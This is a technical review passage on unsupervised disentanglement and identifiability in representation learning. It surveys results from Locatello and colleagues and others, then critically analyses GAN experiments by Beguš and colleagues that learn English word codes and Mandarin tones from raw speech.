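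The experiments used seven image collections with known factors. Three were new versions of dSprites, a set of simple shapes, with random colours, noisy backgrounds or patches of Munch's *The Scream* behind the shapes. The researchers ran each of the six methods on every collection with six penalty strengths and 50 seeds, for a total of 12,600 models. All of them had the same network architecture and ten numbers in the list.

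Six measures compared the learned numbers with the true factors. One of these, the mutual information gap, finds the two learned numbers that carry the most information about each factor. It divides the difference between those two amounts of information by the factor's entropy, then averages the results over all the factors. The score is high when each factor is captured by a single number.

The scores of the six methods overlapped heavily. On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in the scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent. The remaining 41 per cent came from the random seed, and a run with poor settings often beat one with good settings because it had a luckier seed.

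Stronger penalties generally made the numbers less correlated, as intended, when the researchers sampled them with their uncertainty. But the average values, which people normally use as the representation, generally became more correlated. The theorem implies that even independence would not have been enough to pick out the intended factors.

The study was limited to one architecture and to penalty strengths fixed in advance, so some methods might have done better with other strengths. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight collections and reached the same conclusions. They also found that a representation can count as disentangled by one measure but not by another.

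### Choosing a model without labels

Some of the models were good, but finding them without labels is a separate problem from training them. Suppose one run in ten learns the intended factors, the other nine learn scrambled ones, and all ten redraw the images equally well. Neither further training nor any score that depends only on how well a model fits the data gives a reason to prefer the good run.

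Locatello and colleagues first tried the scores that are available without labels, such as the redrawing error and the size of the penalty. None of them reliably tracked disentanglement. They then chose the method and penalty strength that did best on a labelled collection and compared the result with a randomly chosen model:

| Where the chosen settings were tested, always with a new seed | Did at least as well as a random choice |
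|---|---|
| Same collection, same measure | 80.7% |
| Same collection, different measure | 62.6% |
| Different collection, same measure | 59.3% |
| Different collection, different measure | 54.9% |

The result in the last row is about what a coin flip would achieve. Even the first row covers only the choice of settings, so a user with the best settings would still not know which seeds had worked.

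Another approach is to favour models whose results agree across seeds. Locatello and colleagues mention a selection rule of this kind in their 2020 commentary and recommend further study. Agreement shows that training reliably reaches the same solution, but that solution need not be the intended one. In the invented example with pitch, k-means splits the data by sex from almost any starting point, so a designer looking for tone would find almost every run agreeing on the wrong grouping.

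A few labels help much more. Locatello (2021) reports in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* that, across seven image collections, imprecise labels for roughly 0.01 to 0.5 per cent of the images were enough to train good models and to identify which models were good. In a collection of 100,000 images, that is 10 to 500 labels. This is probably the cheapest remedy for many projects, though the training or the selection is no longer unsupervised.

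### Structure that the theorem ignores

The theorem allows any generator, however complicated. Locatello and colleagues acknowledged from the start that real data may have structure that rules out most of the scrambled versions, if the model has a matching inductive bias. Researchers still have to choose which structure to assume.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, propose that each factor should change the image in its own direction, at right angles to the effects of the others. If g is the generator, this means

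(∂g/∂zᵢ) · (∂g/∂zⱼ) = 0 whenever i ≠ j

They prove that this condition makes the factors identifiable, up to their order and the scale of each, if the generator is smooth and invertible and meets another technical condition on how factors interact. The factors must also either be independent, with at most one of them normally distributed, or have bounded ranges, with every combination of values possible. In the second case the factors may be correlated.

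The reflection in the theorem's proof shows why two normal factors would be a problem. Suppose the data are n₁ and n₂ themselves. Like n₁ and n₂, the variables m₁ and m₂ are independent and their directions are at right angles, so neither condition excludes them.

To test the result, Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalizing flows, which are invertible generative networks, on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. The unconstrained flows fitted the data well but consistently failed to recover the factors. Those trained to keep the factors' effects at right angles often recovered them almost perfectly, even when the factors were correlated. But the researchers built the data to satisfy their assumptions, so the experiment confirms the theory without showing that photographs satisfy those assumptions.

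Simon and colleagues' experiment with VAEs is more informative about earlier results. A standard VAE treats its uncertainty about each number separately. Earlier work had shown that this pushes the factors' effects towards right angles. Simon and colleagues replaced this treatment of uncertainty with a more flexible one and changed nothing else. Averaged over ten seeds, the mutual information gap fell from 0.107 to 0.044 on dSprites and from 0.228 to 0.062 on another collection, 3DShapes. Standard VAEs therefore seem to owe some of their success to an easily overlooked bias. The scores were low even with this bias, and they varied a lot between seeds.

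Simon and colleagues' result is compatible with the 2019 theorem, although they present it as a challenge to the claim of impossibility. The theorem rules out success only without inductive biases, and a preference for right angles is an inductive bias.

An assumption of this kind can also pick out factors that the designer did not want. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a rectangular field. Its position could be described by horizontal and vertical coordinates or by distance and angle, and their conditions favour the first because all combinations of the two coordinates occur. For a runner on a curved section of track, the same conditions would favour distance and angle. The model would then be identifiable, but its factors would be distance and angle even if the designer wanted horizontal position.

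### Pairs of images

Another remedy is to give the model slightly more information than separate images provide. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) considered pairs of images that share some factors, like two nearby frames of a video. The training method uses the fact that each pair shares some factors, but the pairs have no labels identifying which ones.

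In the coin example, suppose each pair of images shares either its shape or its side, and the program flips the coin again for the other. A square on the left may then be paired with an ellipse on the left, which changes both a and c but leaves b the same. If every pair must share one of the model's factors, this rules out a and c as the two factors. This works only if some pairs share the side, because a and c would still fit if every pair shared the shape.

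The general theorem, which again concerns continuous factors, makes the following assumptions:

- The factors are independent, and the generator is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse.
- The number of factors that change between the two images is fixed and known.
- For every factor, two randomly chosen pairs have some chance of having that factor, and no other, in common among the factors they share.

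Given unlimited pairs, any model that meets these assumptions and reproduces the distribution of pairs must recover the true factors, up to their order and the scale of each.

In practice the number of changed factors is unknown, so Locatello and colleagues had the program estimate it. The program compares the encoder's outputs for the two images in each pair, number by number. Where they differ little, it treats the factor as shared and averages the two. The researchers trained 6,000 models, either this way or with related methods that were given the shared factors, on five collections, one of them made up of real images of a robot arm. These models clearly outperformed 9,000 unsupervised ones. The researchers could also select among them without labels, using redrawing error, and the models remained competitive when the unsupervised ones were selected with labels.

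This is strong evidence that pairs help, but the researchers made the pairs from the known factors. Results were also better when fewer factors changed. Methods that relied on information about what had changed did worse when that information was incomplete.

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) covers cases with more control, where the pairs for each factor are known to share that factor, differ in it or be ranked by it. Any one of these kinds of pair is enough for a guarantee if it is available for every factor. The rotated copies in *Elastic-InfoGAN* formed similar pairs with the originals, with the same digit at a different angle.

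### Time and other auxiliary variables

A model can also use an extra observed variable, such as the time of a recording. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) summarises the usual conditions for this to work. The hidden factors must be independent once the extra variable is known, their distributions must change enough with it, and different factor values must give different observations. One well-known version also assumes the distributions belong to a particular mathematical family.

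The reflected variables from the proof show how this helps. Suppose that n₁ and n₂ both have a variance of 1 in the morning, but that n₁ has a variance of 4 in the afternoon. In the morning, m₁ and m₂ are independent. In the afternoon their covariance is

0.8 × (−0.6) × 4 + (−0.6) × (−0.8) × 1 = −1.44

so they are no longer independent, and the model can reject them. If both variances had risen to 4, the covariance would have stayed at zero and the extra variable would have been useless.

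The extra variable can be something other than time. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) uses knowledge of which recorded trajectories came from the same physical system. Similarly, knowing which recordings came from the same speaker made it possible to subtract each speaker's average pitch.

### When mixtures are identifiable

Sometimes the model can infer the extra variable. Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, study models in which an unobserved category u determines the distribution of some hidden numbers z, and a network turns these into the observation:

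u → z → x = f(z) + noise

They assume that z follows a normal distribution within each category, so overall it follows a mixture of normal distributions. The network f must be piecewise affine, meaning it consists of flat pieces joined together, as many common networks do. It also must not fold the hidden space onto itself the way |x| folds the number line. Under these assumptions, the data determine the categories up to renaming, and z up to stretching, rotation and shifting, even if the number of categories is unknown.

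To recover the individual numbers in z, up to order, scale and shift, they also need the numbers to be independent within each category, and they need two categories between which each number's variance changes by a different ratio. This is the same as the morning and afternoon example, except that nobody has recorded the time of day.

Kivva and colleagues show that both main assumptions are needed. If f could be any function, it could turn one mixture into another, and the data would no longer determine the categories. They also trained a related model on MNIST ten times. The hidden numbers from different runs correlated at 0.91 to 0.94 on the looser of two measures and at about 0.7 on the stricter one. The runs therefore agreed fairly well with each other, but this doesn't show that they had found the digits. The theory also assumes that training finds the best possible fit and that the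 real data follow the model, and Kivva and colleagues caution that neither is assured.

A perfectly identified model recovers whatever components the mixture contains. If recordings form one component for each combination of sex and tone, the model will have one category for each combination. The invented example has two sexes and two tones, so the model would have four categories, the same four that k-means found. With the four tones of Mandarin, it would have eight.

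### Recent results for discrete factors

*Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) calls the fully unsupervised recovery of hidden causes an open challenge. Statisticians have found fairly simple conditions under which such recovery is possible for discrete factors.

Lee and Gu (2025), in *Deep Discrete Encoders*, consider models with layers of hidden yes/no variables. Such a model is identifiable, up to the order of the variables in each layer, if every hidden variable has at least three "pure children", variables in the layer below that depend on it alone. A weaker guarantee, with a negligible set of exceptions, requires three children that may also depend on other hidden variables.

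*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) also allows the hidden variables to influence one another. K yes/no variables have 2ᴷ possible states, and without further assumptions, any reshuffling of those states gives an equivalent model. Two coins have 4 states and so 24 reshufflings. Of these, 8 only swap the coins or reverse their faces, and the other 16 produce variables like c. With three coins, only 48 of the 40,320 reshufflings just reorder the coins or reverse their faces.

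Zhang and colleagues rule out the others by looking at which observations depend on which factor. They mainly require that enough observations depend on each factor and that no factor's set of observations contains another's. For example, an exam might have some questions that require only algebra and others that require only geometry. A model could describe each student by a, skill in algebra, and b, skill in geometry, or by a and c, where c means having exactly one of the two skills. If it uses a and c, it needs both to work out whether a student can answer a geometry question. Every question that depends on c then also depends on a, which breaks the second condition, so the model must use a and b. A further condition, that having the required skills makes a better answer more likely, determines which value of each factor means having the skill. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*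 (2025) uses a related preference for models with few links between factors and observations.

The result extends to factors with more than two ordered levels, but requires more observed variables. A four-level factor and a two-level factor, like tone and sex, would together require at least 2 × (2 + 1) + 1 = 7 observed variables. The invented recordings have only one, their pitch. Tones also have no natural order, but a related result drops the ordering condition and still recovers the factors up to the names of their levels.

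These conditions suit educational tests better than images. In the coin example, every pixel that differs between a square and an ellipse also depends on which side the shape is on, so the guarantee does not apply to the raw pixels. Zhang and colleagues obtained interpretable factors from simulated images as well as from educational tests, so the method can be useful for images, but whether the guarantee holds depends on how each factor affects the pixels.

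## English words: one code for each word

In one series of experiments, models trained on recorded speech largely found the intended factors, though this was not guaranteed. Beguš (2020), in *CiwGAN and fiwGAN*, trained networks on recordings of single English words without word labels and gave them roughly as many codes as there were words. In the small experiments, most codes produced mainly one word. The choice of recordings probably explains much of this success, because it left few other groupings that would have worked as well.

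### InfoGAN for sound

CiwGAN, short for Categorical InfoWaveGAN, applies the InfoGAN objective to raw audio. The generator turns 100 numbers into 16,384 values of a sound wave, which last just over a second. For five words, five of the 100 numbers form the code, with one set to 1 and the other four to 0. The remaining 95 are noise between −1 and 1. The discriminator gives each recording a score for realism instead of a probability, which makes training more stable. The generator still does best by reproducing the real recordings in their true proportions.

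The Q-network is an extension of the discriminator in the original InfoGAN, but in ciwGAN it is a separate network trained only on generated sounds. Researchers can therefore test it afterwards as a word recogniser on real recordings.

FiwGAN (Featural InfoWaveGAN) uses binary (yes/no) features instead of one number per category. Three features give 2³ = 8 codes, from 000 to 111, enough for eight words. Two words can share a feature, which may stand for something they have in common, such as an [s]. Linguists have long described speech sounds with binary features.

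These models interest linguists because hearing infants also start from unlabelled sound. *Generative Adversarial Phonology* (Beguš, 2020) points out that most computer models of how children learn a sound system start with a ready-made set of speech sounds, and so assume that part of the learning is already done. A GAN starts with the sound wave, so if it arrives at the categories that children learn, general learning mechanisms may be enough to explain them. A GAN's mistakes are useful too. English speakers release a puff of air after the *p* in *pit* but not in *spit*, and an earlier network sometimes made the puff too long in words like *spit*, as young children do.

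### Five words

Beguš took 3,205 recordings of *oily*, *rag*, *suit*, *water* and *year* from TIMIT, a corpus of American English with 630 speakers. After 8,011 training steps, Beguš generated 100 sounds per code, using the same 100 sets of noise for every code and setting the active number to 2 instead of 1. A phonetically trained listener who did not know the exact details of the experiment transcribed the sounds.

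| Code | *suit* | *year* | *water* | *oily* | *rag* | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 12 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 84 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 61 | 26 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 2 |

(For *year*, the paper's running text gives 68 instead of 70.) The best one-to-one matching of codes with words gets 350 of the 500 sounds right, or 70 per cent. Codes unrelated to the words would get about 20 per cent right.

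The fourth code has the weakest match. Beguš matched it with *oily* because *water* already had a better code and no other code produced *oily* as often, but the fourth code produced *water* more than twice as often as *oily*. Beguš supports the match by noting that after 19,244 steps *oily* had risen from 26 to 37 and *water* had fallen from 61 to 48. Over the same period, however, *rag* fell from 98 to 92 and *water* under its own code fell from 84 to 78, and the total number of correct sounds rose only from 350 to 352.

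In the table, the first two codes never gave *water*, *oily* or *rag*, and the next two never gave *suit*, *year* or *rag*. So the network separated three groups of words almost perfectly and mixed words only within the two pairs. The third and fourth codes both gave mostly *water*, so they may also have differed in something besides the word, perhaps the voice. Beguš compared the codes only with words and speech sounds, so the results can't confirm this.

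Some outputs sounded like words that were not in the training data. About 15 of the third code's outputs sounded like *watery*. The first two codes sometimes produced *sear*, probably because four of the recordings of *year* sounded more like *shear*.

### Ten words, and eight words with binary features

With 6,441 recordings of ten words, nine of the words each had their own code, with success rates from 39 per cent for *oily* to 99 per cent for *greasy*. The exception was *rag*, the most successful word in the first experiment, which appeared mainly under a code that produced *dark* 49 times and *rag* 21 times. The leftover code produced mostly sounds that fitted none of the ten words. *Dark* and *rag* both have an *r*, a similar vowel and a similar consonant. How well a code captures a word depends on which other words the model must distinguish it from. The best matching of codes to words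 is correct for 60 per cent of the 1,000 sounds.

FiwGAN had a harder task, with three features for eight words. Six of the words had their own code, at rates of 46 to 61 per cent, but a single code produced *like* and *water* about equally often.

The words containing [s], *ask*, *greasy* and *suit*, all had the first feature switched on. So did *dark*, which has no [s] in its usual pronunciation. But about 27 per cent of the recordings of *dark* that Beguš examined ended in an [s]-like hiss, because the next word was often *suit*. Beguš suggests that the feature stands for [s] and calculates that four given words would share a value of some feature by chance in 6 of 70 arrangements, or 8.6 per cent. This is weak evidence, especially as Beguš seems to have chosen [s] after seeing the results, and some other shared sound might have matched a feature instead.

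### Pushing a code beyond its training range

In training, the active number in a code is always 1. Beguš set it to 2 in the experiments above, and then tried values as high as 15 in the eight-word network. The generator's first layer shows why this can expose what a code controls. Its output is a sum,

h = b + Σₖ cₖWₖ + Σⱼ zⱼVⱼ

where the cₖ are the code numbers, the zⱼ are the noise, b is a constant, and each W or V is a table of weights belonging to one input. Setting a code number to 15 multiplies its contribution by 15 and leaves the noise as it was. The code then largely determines the sound.

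When the code for *dark* was set to 2, the model produced that word 54 times in 100. This rose to 93 at 5 and 100 at 15. The codes for *ask*, *carry* and *water* also reached 100 at 15, and the sounds for each code were almost identical whatever the noise. *Local and non-local dependency learning and emergence of rule-like representations in speech* (2020) reports a similar effect for single noise inputs, where values such as 4.5 make the sound an input controls more frequent and louder.

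A score of 100 at 15 shows which word a code favours, but it is weak evidence of how reliably the code controls the word at 1, the value used in training. The method also fails for some codes. The code 000 has no active number to increase, and a code that seemed to cover both *like* and *year* produced an unclear blend of the two at 10 and above. In a network trained on the whole TIMIT corpus, large values made the output unintelligible.

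Beguš, Leban and Gero (2023), in *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, trained fiwGAN on 2,209 sperm whale calls, which consist of short series of clicks. Within the training range, several features affected the number of clicks. Above it, one feature had by far the strongest effect, though another still had a smaller one. The sounds also grew noisier as the values rose. A further limit of the method is that researchers can test only properties they have thought of and can measure, such as the number and spacing of clicks in this study.

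Šegedin and Beguš (2025), in *Exploring the Encoding of Linguistic Representations in the Fully-Connected Layer*, removed the noise altogether. They trained a ciwGAN on nine words and fed each code's weights W into the later layers by themselves. Each code's weights produced a different one of the nine words. When they did the same with the noise inputs that had the largest weights, they got no recognisable words. This test is close to pushing a code number towards infinity, so it confirms the earlier check more than it adds independent evidence.

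Šegedin and Beguš isolated the part of each table that produced a vowel and found that similar vowels had similar weights in different words. The two *i*-like vowels in *greasy*, for instance, had weights unlike those for the first vowel in *water*. Although each code stood for a whole word, the network built the words partly from shared components.

The later layers hold patterns that do not depend on any particular word. Šegedin (2025), in *A Technique for Isolating Lexically-Independent Phonetic Dependencies in Generative CNNs*, trained a network on six words in one synthetic male voice and made its first layer much narrower. Replacing that layer's output with random numbers produced sequences of speech-like sounds that were not tied to the six words. If [s] never came directly before a vowel in the training words, it tended not to in the random sequences either.

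### Hundreds and thousands of words

For the whole TIMIT corpus, Beguš used 54,378 recordings of 6,229 different words. Thirteen yes/no features gave 2¹³ = 8,192 codes, about a third more than the number of words. This time Beguš, who knew what the experiment was testing for, did the listening himself. He listened to the output of 70 codes but does not report how they were chosen. Of these, 29 gave mostly one recognisable word, 27 gave a consistent pattern of sounds but no clear word, and 14 gave neither.

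A perfect result, with one code for each word, was impossible here because some words were much more common than others. If every feature is on half the time, each code accounts for 1/8,192 of the generated sounds, equivalent to fewer than seven recordings. *Suit* has at least 630 recordings. A generator that reproduced the corpus in its true proportions would need about 95 codes for *suit* alone, while a word with a single recording would need less than a sixth of one. Among the 70, Beguš found six words that had two or three codes each. Most were common words such as *the* and *is*.

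Beguš and Zhou (2022), in *Modeling speech recognition and synthesis simultaneously*, tested the Q-network on real recordings kept out of training. With eight TIMIT words and a ciwGAN, most words had one clearly preferred code. Because the researchers set no codes in this test, this is good evidence that the result is not just an effect of extreme code values.

They then trained a fiwGAN on 757,120 recordings of 508 words from LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobook readings, and examined 20 randomly chosen words. A word passed if its most frequent code was also assigned to it more often than to any other word. Four passed, five tied and eleven failed. The codes often grouped words that sounded alike. For example, the code most typical of *still* was also assigned to *state*, *stand*, *stood* and *story*. When three particular features were all off, 47.9 per cent of the words began with [s], compared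 with 5.0 per cent when all three were on.

### Whether words are the easiest grouping to recover

Beguš accepts that the generator could in principle tie its codes to any acoustic property, but explains the result by saying that any other property would be harder for the Q-network to recover. Beguš also calls words the most informative thing to encode, as does *Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers of generative CNNs trained on waveforms* (2021). This is a separate claim, and it is doubtful. Five equally common words let the code convey ln 5 = 1.61 nats of information, but five equally common bands of pitch would let it convey the same amount. Similarly, bands of slant would have served as well as digits.

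Ease of recovery is a better explanation, since bands of pitch would have the same blurred borders as bands of slant. But the evidence is indirect, because nobody measured how hard the other groupings were to recover. Without that measurement, saying that words were the easiest grouping to recover does little more than repeat that the network found them.

Some words are also common in the recordings for reasons that have little to do with language. According to NIST's *The DARPA TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus (TIMIT)*, every speaker read the same two sentences. One was "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year". The other, in transcripts from the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), was "don't ask me to carry an oily rag like that". Together, they contain all ten of Beguš's words, so each word has only slightly more recordings than there are speakers.

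It helped that the words appeared equally often, because the codes did too, as with InfoGAN and the digits. The fixed sentences also gave each word the same neighbours almost every time, so a code for *year* could draw on whatever is typical of the end of a sentence, just as the hiss from *suit* became part of *dark*.

The large number of speakers made it hard for the codes to represent voices. Five equal groups of the 630 speakers would have had 126 people each, with no obvious feature in common unless the network grouped them by something like pitch. If five people had each recorded every word 126 times, one code per speaker would have fitted the data as well as one code per word.

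The speaker's sex was a poor fit for five codes. With 438 men and 192 women, it carries only 0.61 of the possible 1.61 units of information. Two codes can carry at most ln 2 = 0.69 units, so a network with two words and two codes could have captured most of that information by separating men from women. With equal numbers of each, sex would have fitted exactly as well as the words. Beguš ran no experiment to test this.

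Cutting the speech into words beforehand may have mattered most. Every training example contained one word and otherwise silence or noise, so changing the word changed almost the whole recording. A second of continuous speech might contain three words or parts of words, so no single word would identify it. Beguš names the cutting and the choice of the number of codes as the two supervised aspects of the model. Infants have neither help, and they hear some words far more often than others, mostly from a few people. The experiments therefore show that word categories can emerge from sound without labels, but under much easier conditions than an infant faces.

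The LibriSpeech results suggest that the general principle may hold even where the claim about words fails. With hundreds of words and only nine features, many codes came to represent groups of similar-sounding words, which may have been easier to recover.

### Nasal sounds in English and French

Chen and Elsner (2023), in *Exploring How Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Phonological Representations*, used ciwGAN to study a smaller unit, the nasal sound. French speakers distinguish words by whether a vowel is nasal. In English, a vowel becomes nasal only before a nasal consonant such as *n*, so vowel nasality alone does not distinguish words. They trained a separate network for each language on vowel–consonant sequences. To avoid a possible bias, they excluded recordings of the two TIMIT sentences that every speaker had read, which had supplied most of Beguš's words.

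They searched the noise inputs, rather than the codes, for ones that controlled nasality, and varied those from −5 to 5. In the English network, one input mainly controlled whether the consonant was nasal, and nasal vowels appeared with nasal consonants. In the French network, separate pairs of inputs controlled vowels and consonants. Nasal vowels were typical when one input was positive and another negative, so neither input represented nasality by itself.

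This contradicts the idea that each input controls one property, but it is only indirect evidence about the codes, because the Q-network does not have to recover the noise.

Chen and Elsner also changed the proportions of the training data. The original English set had 5,570 sequences ending in a consonant like *t* and 3,159 ending in a nasal. The network trained on 5,570 of each used combinations of inputs, as the French one had, and occasionally produced a nasal vowel without a nasal consonant, which did not occur in its training data. The balanced French network no longer had inputs that controlled nasal vowels alone. The French comparison is less clear because they also restricted that set to *o*-like vowels. They reported only one network for each set, so some of the differences could also come from the random seed.

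## Mandarin tones: four codes for four tones

Recordings of different words differ in almost everything, but recordings of the same syllable in different tones share their consonants and vowels and differ mainly in pitch. Pitch also depends on who is speaking. Schenck and Beguš took the ciwGAN architecture that Beguš had used for English words and gave it four codes for the four tones. A network trained on three men learned something like the tones, one trained on three women did not, and one trained on all six speakers did so only partly. The published figures are a poor fit for the obvious explanation that men's and women's voices differ in pitch.

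### Tone and sex in one measurement

Linguists write tones as sequences of levels from 1, the bottom of a speaker's pitch range, to 5, the top. Chen and colleagues give tone 1 as 55 (high and level), tone 2 as 35 (rising), tone 3 as 214 (dipping, then rising) and tone 4 as 51 (falling).

The levels are relative, so the top of a man's range may be lower in hertz than the bottom of a woman's. A tone moves the fundamental frequency (F0) up or down within a syllable, while the speaker's sex shifts the whole contour. In *Autocorrelated errors in experimental data in the language sciences*, Baayen, van Rij and colleagues (2016) found that men's voices were 13.6 semitones (more than an octave) lower than women's in a set of English recordings.

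In *Human cortical encoding of pitch in tonal and non-tonal languages*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2021) compared the average tone contours of five women and five men. No contour in absolute pitch identified a tone across speakers. When they rescaled each speaker's pitch by that speaker's average and spread, the contours for each tone matched across speakers and differed from those for the other tones. Individual syllables still varied a lot.

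Mandarin tones are fairly easy to tell apart across speakers because their pitch contours have distinct shapes. According to *Modelling representations in speech normalization of prosodic cues*, speaker differences disturb the perception of Mandarin tones less than they do Cantonese tones, several of which are level and differ only in height. A network could therefore sort Mandarin tones from both sexes by contour shape, but the ciwGAN objective does not favour shape over height.

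### The three networks

The recordings came from Tone Perfect, a database that Catherine Ryu developed for teaching and research (Michigan State University, *Professor Creates Unique Teaching and Research Tool*). Three women and three men from Beijing each read 410 syllables in all four tones, for a total of 9,840 recordings. They read each syllable in isolation, which makes tones much easier to classify than in running speech. Schenck and Beguš wanted an easy test as a baseline for later work on tones that change in context.

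The collection suits the experiment well. Each tone accounts for exactly a quarter of it, so the tones could correspond to four equally common codes. Every speaker says every syllable in every tone, so a network can't infer the tone from the speaker or the syllable. But the codes could also correspond to four sets of similar-sounding syllables, and Schenck and Beguš warn that the codes may represent another phonological category or the speaker's identity.

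They trained one network on 8,934 of the recordings, a second on the 4,448 by women and a third on the 4,486 by men. All three trained for a similar number of steps, so the single-sex networks went through their recordings 950 times and the all-speaker network 500 times. They then generated 9,840 sounds from each network by combining 2,460 sets of noise with each of the four codes. As in the English experiments, they set the active number in each code to 2, above its training value of 1.

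Schenck and Beguš measured F0 at 50 points in each sound and fitted a smooth average curve for each code. The table gives the share of the total variation in F0 that these curves explain. For comparison, the first row gives the share that the real tones explain in the recordings.

| Sounds | Grouped by | Share of F0 variance explained | Shape of the average curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings, all speakers | Tone | 0.267 | The four tones |
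| Network trained on men | Code | 0.12 | High with a slight rise, rising, low, falling |
| Network trained on all speakers | Code | 0.021 | High, falling, two indistinct |
| Network trained on women | Code | 0.018 | One higher than the others, no clear tones |

Schenck and Beguš conclude that only the men-only network consistently encoded four tones. Setting the codes to 2 should strengthen whatever they control, so the shares might have been even lower at the training value.

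Average curves can look more like tones than the individual sounds do. Suppose half the sounds for one code have tone 1, which stays at level 5, and half have tone 4, which falls from 5 to 1. The average falls from 5 to 3 and looks like a falling tone, although half the sounds don't fall at all. In a real example from English intonation, *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis* (2026) grouped pitch contours from 29 speakers, each scaled to the speaker's own mean and spread. The averages for each speaker and tune formed five groups, but the individual recordings formed only two, and these agreed poorly with the five.

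Schenck and Beguš report no count of how often each code produced its tone, so even the men-only network has no accuracy or NMI.

### Why a significant difference is not a match

The codes had a statistically significant effect on F0 in all three networks (p < 0.001), meaning the observed differences in pitch would be very unlikely if the codes had no connection with pitch. But a p-value does not measure the size of the differences or identify their cause.

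With enough measurements, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. Schenck and Beguš had 50 points in each of 9,840 sounds, or 492,000 points, minus the few they discarded. If these points were all independent, codes that explained just 0.01 per cent of the variance would give a p-value far below 0.001. *Too Big to Fail*, a commentary on research with large samples, warns that relying on p-values alone can lead researchers to claim support for results of no practical significance.

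The points are also far from independent, because pitch changes slowly. In the English recordings that Baayen and colleagues analysed, the errors at neighbouring points were so similar that they had to include a correlation of 0.98 between them in the model. With a correlation that strong, 50 successive points would estimate a contour's average pitch only about as precisely as 1.4 independent measurements. After allowing for this, they found little evidence that four types of compound noun differed in their pitch contours, contrary to the original analysis. Schenck and Beguš used the same software but report no such correction, so their p-values are probably too small.

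Even if the p-value is correct, something other than tone could explain the differences in pitch between codes. Codes for individual speakers would differ significantly in pitch because the speakers' voices differ, and codes for syllable length might too. *Enhancing lexical tone learning for second language speakers* (Cao, Pavlik and Bidelman, 2024) cites average lengths for eight men saying *ma*, which range from 214 milliseconds for tone 4 to 349 for tone 3. A code for long syllables would therefore contain a disproportionate number of tone 3 syllables, and its average pitch curve would differ from those of the other codes even if the network had sorted the syllables only by length.

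### Two bits of information, half of them about tone

Training can succeed completely even when the codes don't match the tones. In an invented example, men and women each supply half of the recordings, all four tones are equally common, and the network learns the codes in this table. The numbers are sounds per hundred.

| Code | Voice | Tone 1 | Tone 2 | Tone 3 | Tone 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
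| A | Men | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Men | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| C | Women | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| D | Women | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Each code covers a quarter of the recordings, so these codes can satisfy the objective perfectly, as equal bands of slant can for the digits. Four equally likely codes carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, and a Q-network that can distinguish the sexes and the two pairs of tones recovers both bits.

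Knowing the code narrows the tone down from four possibilities to two, so the codes carry 1 bit about tone. The tones themselves have an entropy of 2 bits, as do the codes, which gives

NMI with tone = 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5

Sex has an entropy of only 1 bit, and the codes reveal all of it:

NMI with sex = 2 × 1 / (2 + 1) = 0.67

The best one-to-one matching pairs A with tone 1, C with tone 2, B with tone 3 and D with tone 4. Half of each code's sounds then have the right tone, so the accuracy is 50 per cent.

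A network that had learned the tones but made many mistakes could have the same 50 per cent accuracy. If each code produced its own tone half of the time and each of the other three a sixth of the time, NMI with tone would be only 0.10.

Codes for the wrong category may explain more of the variance in F0 than codes for the right one, so the share of variance explained can't replace these scores. In the earlier invented example, with two tones and two sexes, a split by sex explains 2,025 of the 2,425 units of variance in pitch, or 84 per cent, and a split by tone explains the remaining 16 per cent.

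### How well sex explains the failures

Schenck and Beguš trained on each sex separately to see whether the network would learn the tones better without the difference in pitch between men and women. The men-only network learned them better, but the women-only network explained slightly less of the variance than the all-speaker one. So the difference between the sexes can't fully explain why the all-speaker network didn't learn the tones better. They say the women's result is unclear, since women's wider pitch range should have made their tones easier to learn.

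The all-speaker network's codes explained only 2.1 per cent of the variance in F0, which also suggests that they did not represent sex. Codes that separated men from women should explain a large share of that variance. This is an inference from the published results, and a weak association with sex is still possible. If men's voices made up 60 per cent of the sounds for two codes and 40 per cent for the other two, the codes would capture only 4 per cent of the variance that sex causes.

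The all-speaker codes may therefore represent something other than pitch, such as a group of vowels or consonants. With 410 syllables and only four codes, the network could have grouped similar syllables, much as the codes in the LibriSpeech experiment grouped similar words. Or the codes may have represented very little, because the Q-network never learned to recover them. Schenck and Beguš don't report how well it recovered the codes, which would help decide between these explanations.

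Comparing the men-only network's 0.12 with the 0.267 for real speech probably makes the network look better than it was. The 0.267 comes from recordings of both sexes, and differences between the sexes add variance that tone cannot explain. If sex accounted for half of the total variance, and the tones were equally clear in men and women, tone would explain about 53 per cent of the variance within either sex. The network's 12 per cent would then be less than a quarter of the figure for real speech, instead of nearly half. Schenck and Beguš describe the men-only network as approaching the level of natural Mandarin, but testing this fairly would require the figure for the men's recordings alone.

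Chen and colleagues' supervised classifier was also less accurate on women's tones, but their results suggest that this was mostly because of the unit used for pitch. The classifier identified 96.0 per cent of men's tones and 76.7 per cent of women's with pitch in hertz, and 99.1 and 96.6 per cent with pitch in semitones. Converting to semitones makes the range that a tone covers more similar in high and low voices. Schenck and Beguš trained their networks on sound waves, which are in neither unit, so this is only a possible explanation for their networks' difficulty with women's tones.

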